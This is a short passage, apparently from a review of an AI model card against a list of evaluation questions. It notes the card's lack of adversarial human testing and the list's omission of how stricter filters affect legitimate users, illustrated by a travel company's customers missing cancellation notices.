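The card answers the questions about versions and attempts well, which most of the early reports did not. Its main gap is the lack of testing by a determined human opponent, which Anthropic's planned bounty should provide.

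The question bank also lacks a question about how repairs affect legitimate users, though it includes one about how a team will evaluate whether the repairs are effective. The travel company could give a respectable answer to every question on the list about its stricter filter, and its report would still leave out the customers who missed their cancellation notices.
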